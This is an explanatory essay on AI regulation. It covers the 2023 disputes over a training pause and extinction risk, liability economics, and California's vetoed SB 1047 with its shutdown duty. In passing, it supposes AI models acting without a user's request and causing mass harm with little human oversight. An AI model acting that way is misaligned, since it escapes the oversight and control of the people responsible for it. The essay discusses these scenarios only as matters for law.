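# Regulating speculative and realised risks from general-purpose AI: strict liability and mandatory safety controls

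## The dispute and the legal terms it uses

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into many products. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have argued about what developers of these models should have to do for safety and what they should owe when a model contributes to an injury. Lawmakers have two main tools. Safety regulation requires a company to take precautions in advance, such as testing a model, letting outsiders audit it and keeping the means to switch it off. Liability lets an injured person sue the company afterwards and recover money.

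How well strict liability or mandatory safety controls work depends heavily on the type of harm. In one case, a person dies after months of conversations with a chatbot, and the family blames the chatbot's replies. In another, an attacker plans an assault with a model's help and kills several thousand people. Families have already filed lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, but nobody has carried out the mass attack. Accident law has most of what it needs to deal with the single death: a known victim, a record of the conversations and a company with money. Proving that the chatbot caused the death is still hard. After the mass attack, a court could do very little for anyone, but a law meant to prevent it has to impose costs today based on a forecast that may be wrong.

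A realised harm is an injury or loss that has occurred and that someone attributes to an AI system. A speculative risk is a harm that has not occurred at the scale people fear. Critics of regulation use the word "speculative" to cast doubt, while supporters call the same harm foreseeable. Catastrophic harm means mass death, mass injury or very large loss, and each law sets its own threshold. A precursor incident is a real event with limited damage that shows part of the route to a much larger harm. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a possible example.

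The debate often runs two questions together. Which harms should the law target? And should it act before anyone is hurt, or after? People who fear catastrophe tend to want rules in advance, and people who care about present injuries tend to talk about accountability, so it is easy to assume that an answer to one question settles the other. It doesn't. All four combinations are possible:

| | Law acts before harm | Law acts after harm |
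|---|---|---|
| **Realised harms** | A duty to label synthetic media or to disclose training data | A family's lawsuit over a death |
| **Speculative risks** | Audits, a pause in training, a duty to keep a shutdown capability (the technical ability to stop, slow or restrict a model) | A rule that a developer must pay for mass deaths that its model helps to cause |

A single bill can fall into more than one category. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included both a shutdown duty and liability provisions. "After harm" describes when a court acts, but the law starts to affect companies earlier, because a company that expects to pay for a death has a reason to spend money on preventing it. Regulation can also take effect early through pre-harm enforcement, which means a penalty or an order for breaking a safety duty even though nobody has yet been injured.

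### The quarrel of 2023

The argument took its present shape between March and June 2023. On 22 March an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal courts and a very high bar for software. The letter has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

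People remember the letter for the pause it called for, but it also demanded longer-lasting and much more ordinary measures: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, a system of audit and certification, and "liability for AI-caused harm".

The letter cited research including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell criticised the letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." All four published a full reply on 31 March through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed the exploitation of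 workers, "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also objected to the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds", because such language moves responsibility away from the companies that build the systems.

The camp concerned with present harms wanted companies to disclose training data and model architectures, people always to know when they are looking at synthetic media, and builders to be accountable for their products' outputs. The disclosure duties would bind a company before anyone is hurt. The camp that feared catastrophe asked for liability, among other measures, and both camps supported watermarks. The two sides were much closer on legal tools than the tone of the exchange suggests. They disagreed mainly about which harms deserved legislators' time.

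That difference sharpened on 30 May, when a non-profit called the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the number of signatories at more than 350. The statement addresses which harms to target but not the question of timing, and it does not mention audits, lawsuits or any other instrument. The widely quoted sentence was about extinction, but the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, added in the press release that the world also had to address immediate risks such as malicious use and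 misinformation.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were already pressing. They added that if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments, which they had not done. This is a good debating point, but it proves less than it seems to, because a person can believe both that a danger is ten years away and that building the institutions to meet it will take ten years.

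In June the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price criticises it in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). As he quotes it, the editorial called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and argued that they suit technology firms, because the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Price responds with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a crude yardstick, he argues that a technology that could end the human species should be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 100,000 flights leave each day and perhaps three a year end in a serious accident, a rate of roughly one in ten million.

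An obvious objection to this rule is that it would forbid almost anything if somebody described a large enough disaster. Price replies that the estimated probabilities for AI are far from tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites the usual figure, from a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to outcomes such as human extinction. Price concedes that such probabilities are imprecise and contested, and how far to rely on them is an open question. His rule establishes that a government should look into the danger, but not whether it should respond with an audit, a ban or a right to sue, or how much money it should make companies spend.

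Others declined to choose between present harms and extreme risks. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that taking the extreme danger seriously is no reason to stop talking about present harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), which the pause letter cites, goes further and contends that the social and political damage from today's systems can make other existential risks worse. On that view, a law against present harms also somewhat reduces the risk of catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their paper a first step and do not quantify the effect, so it gives legislators a reason not to treat the two concerns as strict alternatives, but little help in dividing a budget between them.

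### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

The *Nature* editorial and the DAIR reply both rely on the causal claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides one version of this claim into two steps, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and the hype then distracts from present harms. Both steps are open to doubt. The launch of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, in which case the worry did not cause the boom. Even if it did, more investment need not mean less attention to present harms, since companies have shown strong concern about immediate harms that damage their brands. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation while praising self-regulation could well distract from today's problems.

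Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people care less about immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The participants came from Prolific, which recruits people for surveys, and nobody took part twice. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as an existential threat. Another group read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated outcomes on one or more of three measures: whether AI could cause them, how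 likely they were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose in the first study, by 0.18 points on the same scale, though they should have fallen if concern were a fixed quantity. The third study found only a weaker rise, which was not significant after statistical correction.

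One result does suggest that existential headlines may distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with an adjusted P value of 0.051, just above the customary cut-off of 0.05. In the larger third study, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. A rough calculation from the published P value suggests that the third study's result is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4. In that study, too, participants in every group thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

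So the simple psychological version of the distraction argument looks wrong, at least for survey participants who have just read five headlines. A survey participant can rate two dangers eight out of ten each, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill this session has to pick one, and lobbyists, donors, staff and the experts it happened to invite all influence that choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also cautions that the experiments don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". Settling the question would require tracking bills, hearings and enforcement budgets over several years.

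Some politicians take the worry about distraction seriously. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated, though it accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe, and said that such fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and child sexual exploitation material. This warning does not show that policymakers have been distracted, and if anything it is weak evidence that the Lords had noticed the present harms.

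### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Lawmakers who want developers to pay for harm must still decide which conditions make a developer liable, and the three standard answers lead to quite different results.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message is liable, but would not be if they had been driving slowly and watching the road. Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of the care taken. A firm that uses explosives to clear rock must pay for a neighbour's broken wall even if it took every precaution. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that negligence is the normal rule and that courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective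 product. If a water heater ruptures and wrecks the owner's basement, the owner's claim depends on whether the heater had a defect.

In the basic economic model, strict liability and negligence lead people to take the same care, provided that courts set the negligence standard correctly and injurers can pay for the harm they cause. If a person spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x) and does harm h. The expected cost to society is therefore x + p(x)h, which is smallest at some level of care x*. A strictly liable person bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, and so chooses x*. Under negligence, the court sets x* as the standard, and a person owes h for an accident only if they spent less than that, so their cheapest choice is to spend exactly x*.

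Negligence and strict liability lead people to undertake different amounts of a risky activity. Suppose that proper precautions cost the blasting firm $1,000 per blast and still leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of $2 million in damage, which is an expected harm of $2,000 per blast. Under negligence, the careful firm never pays for damage, so it will set off any blast worth more than $1,000 to it. Under strict liability, each blast costs it $3,000 on average. Blasts worth between $1,000 and $3,000 therefore go ahead only under negligence, and each is an expected net loss to society. The corresponding decision for an AI developer is whether to train or release a model at all, so strict liability appeals to people who think that some models remain dangerous however careful the developer is.

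Strict liability also requires courts to know less. They have to measure the harm, but they don't have to work out what the defendant did and should have done, as they would in a negligence case. Shavell points out that the negligence standard leaves out any precaution a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, so people have no legal reason to take it. Driving has a century of custom to help define reasonable care, but nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means in training a large AI model.

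His survey also distinguishes customers from strangers. If buyers can see that a water heater is risky, they will pay less for it, so the manufacturer has a commercial reason to make it safe even without liability. If they can't see the risk, liability has to provide that reason instead. The chatbot user in the opening example is a customer, so market pressure offers some protection, however faint. The thousands who die in the attack are strangers who bought nothing from the developer, and without liability or regulation the product's price would not reflect their deaths at all.

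### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, also wrote the standard comparison of liability with regulation, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984). He compares the two on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Firms usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which favours liability. A regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for all of them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that the best single standard fits the firm of average risk, so safer firms do too much and more dangerous firms too little. Under liability, each firm chooses its own precautions based on what it knows. The paper also considers the opposite case,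 in which the regulator has information that firms lack and can correct them when they underestimate a danger. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, see the test results first and in the most detail. But according to the pause letter, not even the creators of these systems can understand or reliably predict them. If that is right, developers have less of an advantage, though it doesn't follow that a regulator knows any more than they do.

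The liability system breaks down when a catastrophe causes more harm than the developer can pay for. Lawyers and economists call a defendant judgment-proof when the damages it owes exceed its assets and insurance. A hypothetical developer worth $10 billion, with no insurance, that caused $1 trillion of harm could pay its victims only 1 per cent of what they lost. The effect on its behaviour beforehand is worse than the shortfall in compensation. If a safety programme would cut the yearly chance of this disaster by 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $1 million to the company. A company that looks only at its own expected losses will turn the programme down at a price of $20 million, and higher damages will not change that decision because it can never lose more than its $10 billion.

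A negligence rule handles this problem slightly better than strict liability, because a company that takes due care avoids all liability and so has more to gain from taking care. Shavell finds that this advantage disappears once the company's assets fall far enough below the harm. The company also won't voluntarily buy insurance to cover the gap. In his example, a person with $10,000 buys $100,000 of cover, and most of the premium pays for $90,000 of losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. The remedies he lists include compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, a tax on expected harm and direct regulation. In the invented case, a tax on a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 would come to $100 million, which a $10 billion company can pay, but someone would first have to estimate that risk.

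The Shavell paper of 1983 gives two reasons, drawn from health and environmental cases, why some injurers are never sued: the harm may be difficult to trace to its source, or so widely dispersed that no single victim finds a lawsuit worth the trouble. A chatbot leaves a transcript, which helps a family trace the harm. After a mass attack, investigators would have to establish which model the attacker used and whether the attacker could have managed without it. The chance of avoiding a successful suit further weakens an incentive already reduced by limited assets. If the hypothetical developer expects victims to sue successfully only half the time, its stake in the safety programme drops from $1 million to $500,000.

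Courts spend money only when someone has suffered harm. Compliance with regulation is ordinarily checked whether or not harm occurs, as Shavell (2012) observes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. This gives liability an administrative cost advantage that grows as accidents become rarer, so it is greatest for catastrophes. But assessing the losses of a very large number of victims one at a time can cost far more than inspecting the few companies at the frontier every year.

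Shavell concluded in 1984 that ordinary accidents belong mainly to liability and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct regulation as well. On his factors, the chatbot death looks much more like an ordinary accident, and the mass attack looks like an extreme version of the hazard. In the 1983 model, the best policy is often to use both, with a safety standard somewhat lower than regulation alone would require, because the threat of a lawsuit pushes the most dangerous firms to do more than the standard requires. But when firms can pay for only a small fraction of the harm, or victims hardly ever sue, liability adds nothing and the regulator has to set the full standard. The invented developer, with 1 per cent of the damage at stake, is probably in that position. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much harm firms of this kind tend to cause and how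 far each extra dollar of care reduces the chance of it, and nobody has those numbers for a catastrophe that has never happened.

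## California's SB 1047: a shutdown duty and liability, vetoed in 2024

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which combined safety regulation with liability to guard against catastrophic harm. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut their models down, and answer to California's Attorney General if they were careless. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Much of the public argument concerned earlier drafts, and several of the best-known objections do not apply to the enrolled text, the version sent to the governor (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024).

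### The models and harms it covered

The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer calculated the cost itself, using average cloud prices at the start of training. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on additional data, became the developer of a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the two computing thresholds every year. It could not change the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

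The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It included other grave harms "of comparable severity" as well. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as mass casualties.

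In each case the model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, so the bill would not have covered a developer whose model gave an attacker facts printed in any chemistry textbook. It also would not have covered a single death after months of conversations with a chatbot. Every harm on the list was speculative in 2024, and the definition did not help families who had suffered a realised harm.

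### What developers had to do

The bill required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, and to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the company would test for critical harm, how the tests would account for later modifications by others, and when the company would shut the model down. Senior staff had to ensure that employees followed it. The company had to publish a copy, redacted to protect trade secrets and public safety, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

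Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, keep the test results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year.

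The bill would also have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about any event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such events included the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and a model acting without a user's request.

### The "full shutdown"

The bill's best-known duty, which critics called a kill switch, required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train a covered model. A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, certain fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software.

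The shutdown duty would therefore have covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled. A company that ran a model on its own servers and also let people download the weights would have needed the means to stop the copies on its servers, but not stolen copies or those on other people's computers. This limit made the duty possible to obey, but it also excluded the copies that would be hardest to stop.

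Under the bill, the developer wrote the conditions for a shutdown into its protocol and decided when to carry one out. No official could order a shutdown directly, but the Attorney General could ask a court to do so. The developer had to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a power company relied on the model, for example, stopping it without warning might itself cause damage. The clause did not forbid a shutdown in that situation, explain how to weigh the two risks, or require anyone to arrange a substitute in advance.

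The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the resources that customer was using. It defined a cluster as machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days. The operator could therefore have cut off someone running a downloaded model on rented machines at that scale, even though the original developer had no control over the copy.

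### Enforcement, and what changed in August

In mid-August an Assembly committee passed the bill with amendments meant to make it more acceptable to the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic (2024), the developer of Claude, described the earlier version in a letter of 23 July asking for changes. That version would have required developers to test enough to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and would have let the state sue for large penalties even if nobody had been hurt. It would have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance. Fortune (2024) reported that the amendments also replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one.

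| | Before August 2024 | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| **Fines on developers for safety violations without injury or loss** | Broadly available | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| **State oversight** | New Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
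| **Lying to the government** | Criminal penalty | Civil penalty |

A developer could run every known test and still be unable to assure anyone that its model was safe. It could, however, show a court that it had been careful, because care is judged by conduct rather than results.

After the change, the Attorney General could fine a developer for a safety violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, a first fine could not exceed $10 million, which is 2 per cent of the bill's $500 million damage threshold. The Attorney General could also seek damages, which had no such cap, and an injunction, which required no injury. A developer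 whose only violation was refusing to publish a protocol would probably have faced a court order but no fine. A cluster operator that failed to check its customers, however, could be fined up to $50,000 without any such harm or threat.

The amended bill still allowed some enforcement before harm occurred, though less than earlier versions had. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the injunction power "a vector for overreach". It also pointed out that although the Legislature had dropped the dedicated regulator, some of that division's powers had moved to the Government Operations Agency, which would issue binding rules for auditors.

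### Why this was not strict liability

SB 1047 would have made developers liable for breaching its duties, chiefly the duty to take reasonable care. A company that had tested its model properly, protected it and followed a sound safety protocol would have had a defence if a terrorist still used the model in an attack. Under strict liability, the company could have been held liable despite taking that care.

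The enrolled text listed four factors for courts to consider in judging reasonable care: the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. A court would have had no reason to consider these factors under strict liability. They were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have helped a defendant but not guaranteed that it avoided liability.

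The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm came closest to strict liability. It did not mention the developer's care, and a company could conceivably have broken it through an honest mistake, even if it had acted competently. But the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, not just that a catastrophe had happened. The ban would also have served part of the purpose for which economists recommend strict liability, because it would have barred even a careful company from releasing a model that remained too dangerous.

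The bill gave victims no new right to sue but left their existing rights unchanged. Anthropic described the liability provisions as clarifying existing tort law, so that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others. The bill also voided contracts that shifted this liability onto customers, and allowed courts to disregard corporate structures set up to avoid paying. It did not require insurance or a minimum level of assets, so if a developer was unable to pay damages, its incentive to take care would have had to come from the audits, the release ban and the shutdown duty.

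### Open models

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, made a widely read case against the bill on 6 August, before the amendments, in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (Li, 2024). She argued that no developer can predict every use of its model, so holding the original developer liable for misuse would push companies to act defensively. She also said the kill switch would "devastate" open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might delete, and that students would lose access to the models they study.

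Yoshua Bengio replied nine days later in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024), an article that Wiener's office had helped to place. He pointed out that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, and said that this exception was meant to make compliance possible for open-source developers. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made the same point to Li in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, and added that developers had to take reasonable safeguards but did not have to eliminate the risk. They were both right about the enrolled text. A student who had downloaded a model would have kept it, and could have fine-tuned it for less than $10 million without becoming a developer under the bill.

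Li's argument about liability is harder to dismiss, because the duty of reasonable care applied to derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them. A company that publishes a model's weights can't correct a mistake after release by blocking a user or changing a filter, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers, so it has to consider beforehand that someone will remove the safeguards. Mark Lemley, a law professor interviewed in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would remain "a significant burden".

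Bengio did not really deny this. He wrote that developers of open models much more advanced than those of 2024 would have to do more to comply than ban "illegal activity" in their terms of service. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography and that nobody could now withdraw. He thought a democratic process should decide how much of this risk to accept. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener said that he valued open models and that the bill reduced risk upstream without unduly burdening those who built on them. This looks correct for most people who use open models. It is less reassuring for a company deciding whether to publish the weights of a model that has just done well on a test of weapons knowledge, but the bill was supposed to make that decision harder.

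### Regulating models or uses

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, objected to the bill's whole design, arguing in TIME that legislators should regulate applications rather than the technology. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, so he argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender or the bomb than the motor.

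This argument is persuasive for most uses of AI. A hospital that uses a model to read scans knows its patients, its equipment and the consequences of an error, while the model's developer does not. A rule for the hospital can also be much more precise than a rule for every possible use of the model.

The argument is weaker when the user is an attacker, because a law on applications works only if whoever makes or operates the application is willing to obey it. A terrorist group designing a pathogen is already breaking the most serious criminal laws, so a further rule about its use of software would add nothing. That leaves only the model's developer and the company that supplies the computing power to regulate.

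Anthropic's July letter gives a reason for holding the developer responsible. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts rightly do not blame the laptop's maker, which has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse. The comparison with a motor therefore depends on how well refusals and other safeguards work, an empirical question that Ng's example leaves out. If attackers can easily get round them, a model is more like a motor than Anthropic supposed, and the remaining precaution is not to release it.

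Bengio's own comparison was weaker because Ng could agree with it. Bengio observed that society already regulates cars, electrical appliances and buildings for safety, but these are applications in Ng's sense.

Li also complained, correctly, that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes, which revived the 2023 quarrel over which harms deserve legislators' time. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks posed by AI" in the previous 30 days, so debating the bill had not stopped the Legislature from acting on present harms. However, one session in one state can't show what happens elsewhere, or how many more such bills might have passed without the fight over SB 1047.

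### Who should regulate, and when

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should handle risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it has the security agencies and technical experts. He argued that separate state laws would create competition for those scarce experts and might drive engineers and companies out of California. He suggested that states deal with matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. This would make states responsible for realised harms and leave speculative ones to Congress, which had not passed a law on them.

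Wiener answered that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This was slightly unfair, since Kwon had objected to state agencies enforcing the safety protocols, though not to what the protocols had to contain. According to a copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki, Wiener also cited national security figures who backed the bill, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre. The threat to leave the state was weak because the bill would have covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based.

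Kwon was right that federal agencies know more about weapons. The bill partly addressed this by requiring state guidance to be consistent with that of the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, and by not applying where federal law preempted it. Bengio too would have preferred a federal law, but he thought Congress was gridlocked. In August, Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time, and estimated that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years.

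Anthropic originally argued, in July, that the state should punish companies for causing catastrophes but not tell them how to prevent them. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but they could decide its contents. If a catastrophe followed and a poor protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share liability. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing an internal safety policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. The company argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong things. Its approach would also let sceptics decline, "at their own peril", to spend money on risks they didn't believe in.

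This is the familiar argument that firms know more about their own risks than a regulator does, and it has force in a field this new. But a developer sceptical of the risks endangers other people's lives as well as its own assets, and the July letter offered no solution to the problem of a judgment-proof defendant. The August letter at least listed insurance regulation among the possible remedies.

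Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". This is in tension with his praise for a bill that relied on developers to assess their own risks, though the bill's annual audit partly reconciles the two. Senator Wiener's office made a more modest case, saying after the Assembly vote that the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies also supported the bill. Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it.

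By then Anthropic had become more favourable to the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the August letter that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He estimated that the Legislature had gone about halfway towards the July proposals. A year later, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the disclosure law that followed, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" the earlier effort. That description fits the July draft better than the enrolled bill, which Anthropic had praised in August 2024 for leaving the details of the protocol to the companies. However, the shutdown and audit duties were mandates in every version.

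### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16. Ghaffary (2024) reported a tally of 41 to 9 that evening, probably because some members added their votes later. The Senate accepted the amendments on 29 August by 30 to 9.

Polls on the bill are nearly useless as a guide to public opinion because they described it so differently. In late August the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found about 70 per cent of Californians in support, after telling them that the bill required safety tests and made companies liable if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 per cent in support, after telling respondents that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats".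 Few small startups would reach the bill's threshold of $100 million spent on training a single model.

In his veto message, Newsom accepted much of the case for the bill. He agreed with Wiener that the law should act before harm occurs, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, saying that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act.

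Newsom objected to how the bill determined which models it covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

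Senator Wiener's office objected that the veto message faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far, but the two criticisms are compatible. If size is a poor guide to danger, a test based on size will cover harmless models and miss harmful ones. The enrolled text also supports Newsom's point about small models. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum training cost, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train, whatever the agency learned about it. A fixed cost threshold also misses more models as training becomes cheaper.

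The complaint about basic functions is less convincing. The bill's duties applied once to each covered model, however people used it. A company that used a covered model to draft emails would have had no duties under the bill, and the model's supplier would have had to do the same testing with or without that use.

Newsom's preferred test, based on risky use, is also hard to apply early enough. SB 1047 would have required a developer to arrange security, a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training started, when there was no model to test and there were no customers. Planned computing power and cost are among the few things known at that point. A law based on risky use can apply only once someone has a use in mind, which is late for preventing theft of the weights and too late if the developer has already published them. The settings Newsom named, such as critical decisions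 and sensitive data, would also cover hospitals, banks and employers but not someone planning a biological attack at home. A better law might have used size to decide which developers must prepare and test, and the test results to decide which must do more.

Supporters thought the veto message also overstated the burden. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, summarised most of the required safeguards as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. His summary omits the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which would have given courts some say over whether the policy was adequate.

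Newsom proposed that a group of experts led by Li develop new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted that she had vocally opposed the bill and that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The Legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but did not do so by the 30 November deadline. In the Assembly, an override required 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

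## The disclosure and audit laws that followed in California, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked a group of academics what California should do instead. They reported in June 2025, and by the end of 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models. Like SB 1047, these laws target catastrophic harm, but they omit its shutdown requirement and liability provisions. Developers must instead describe their precautions, report serious incidents and, in Illinois, submit to audits.

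### Laws that produce evidence

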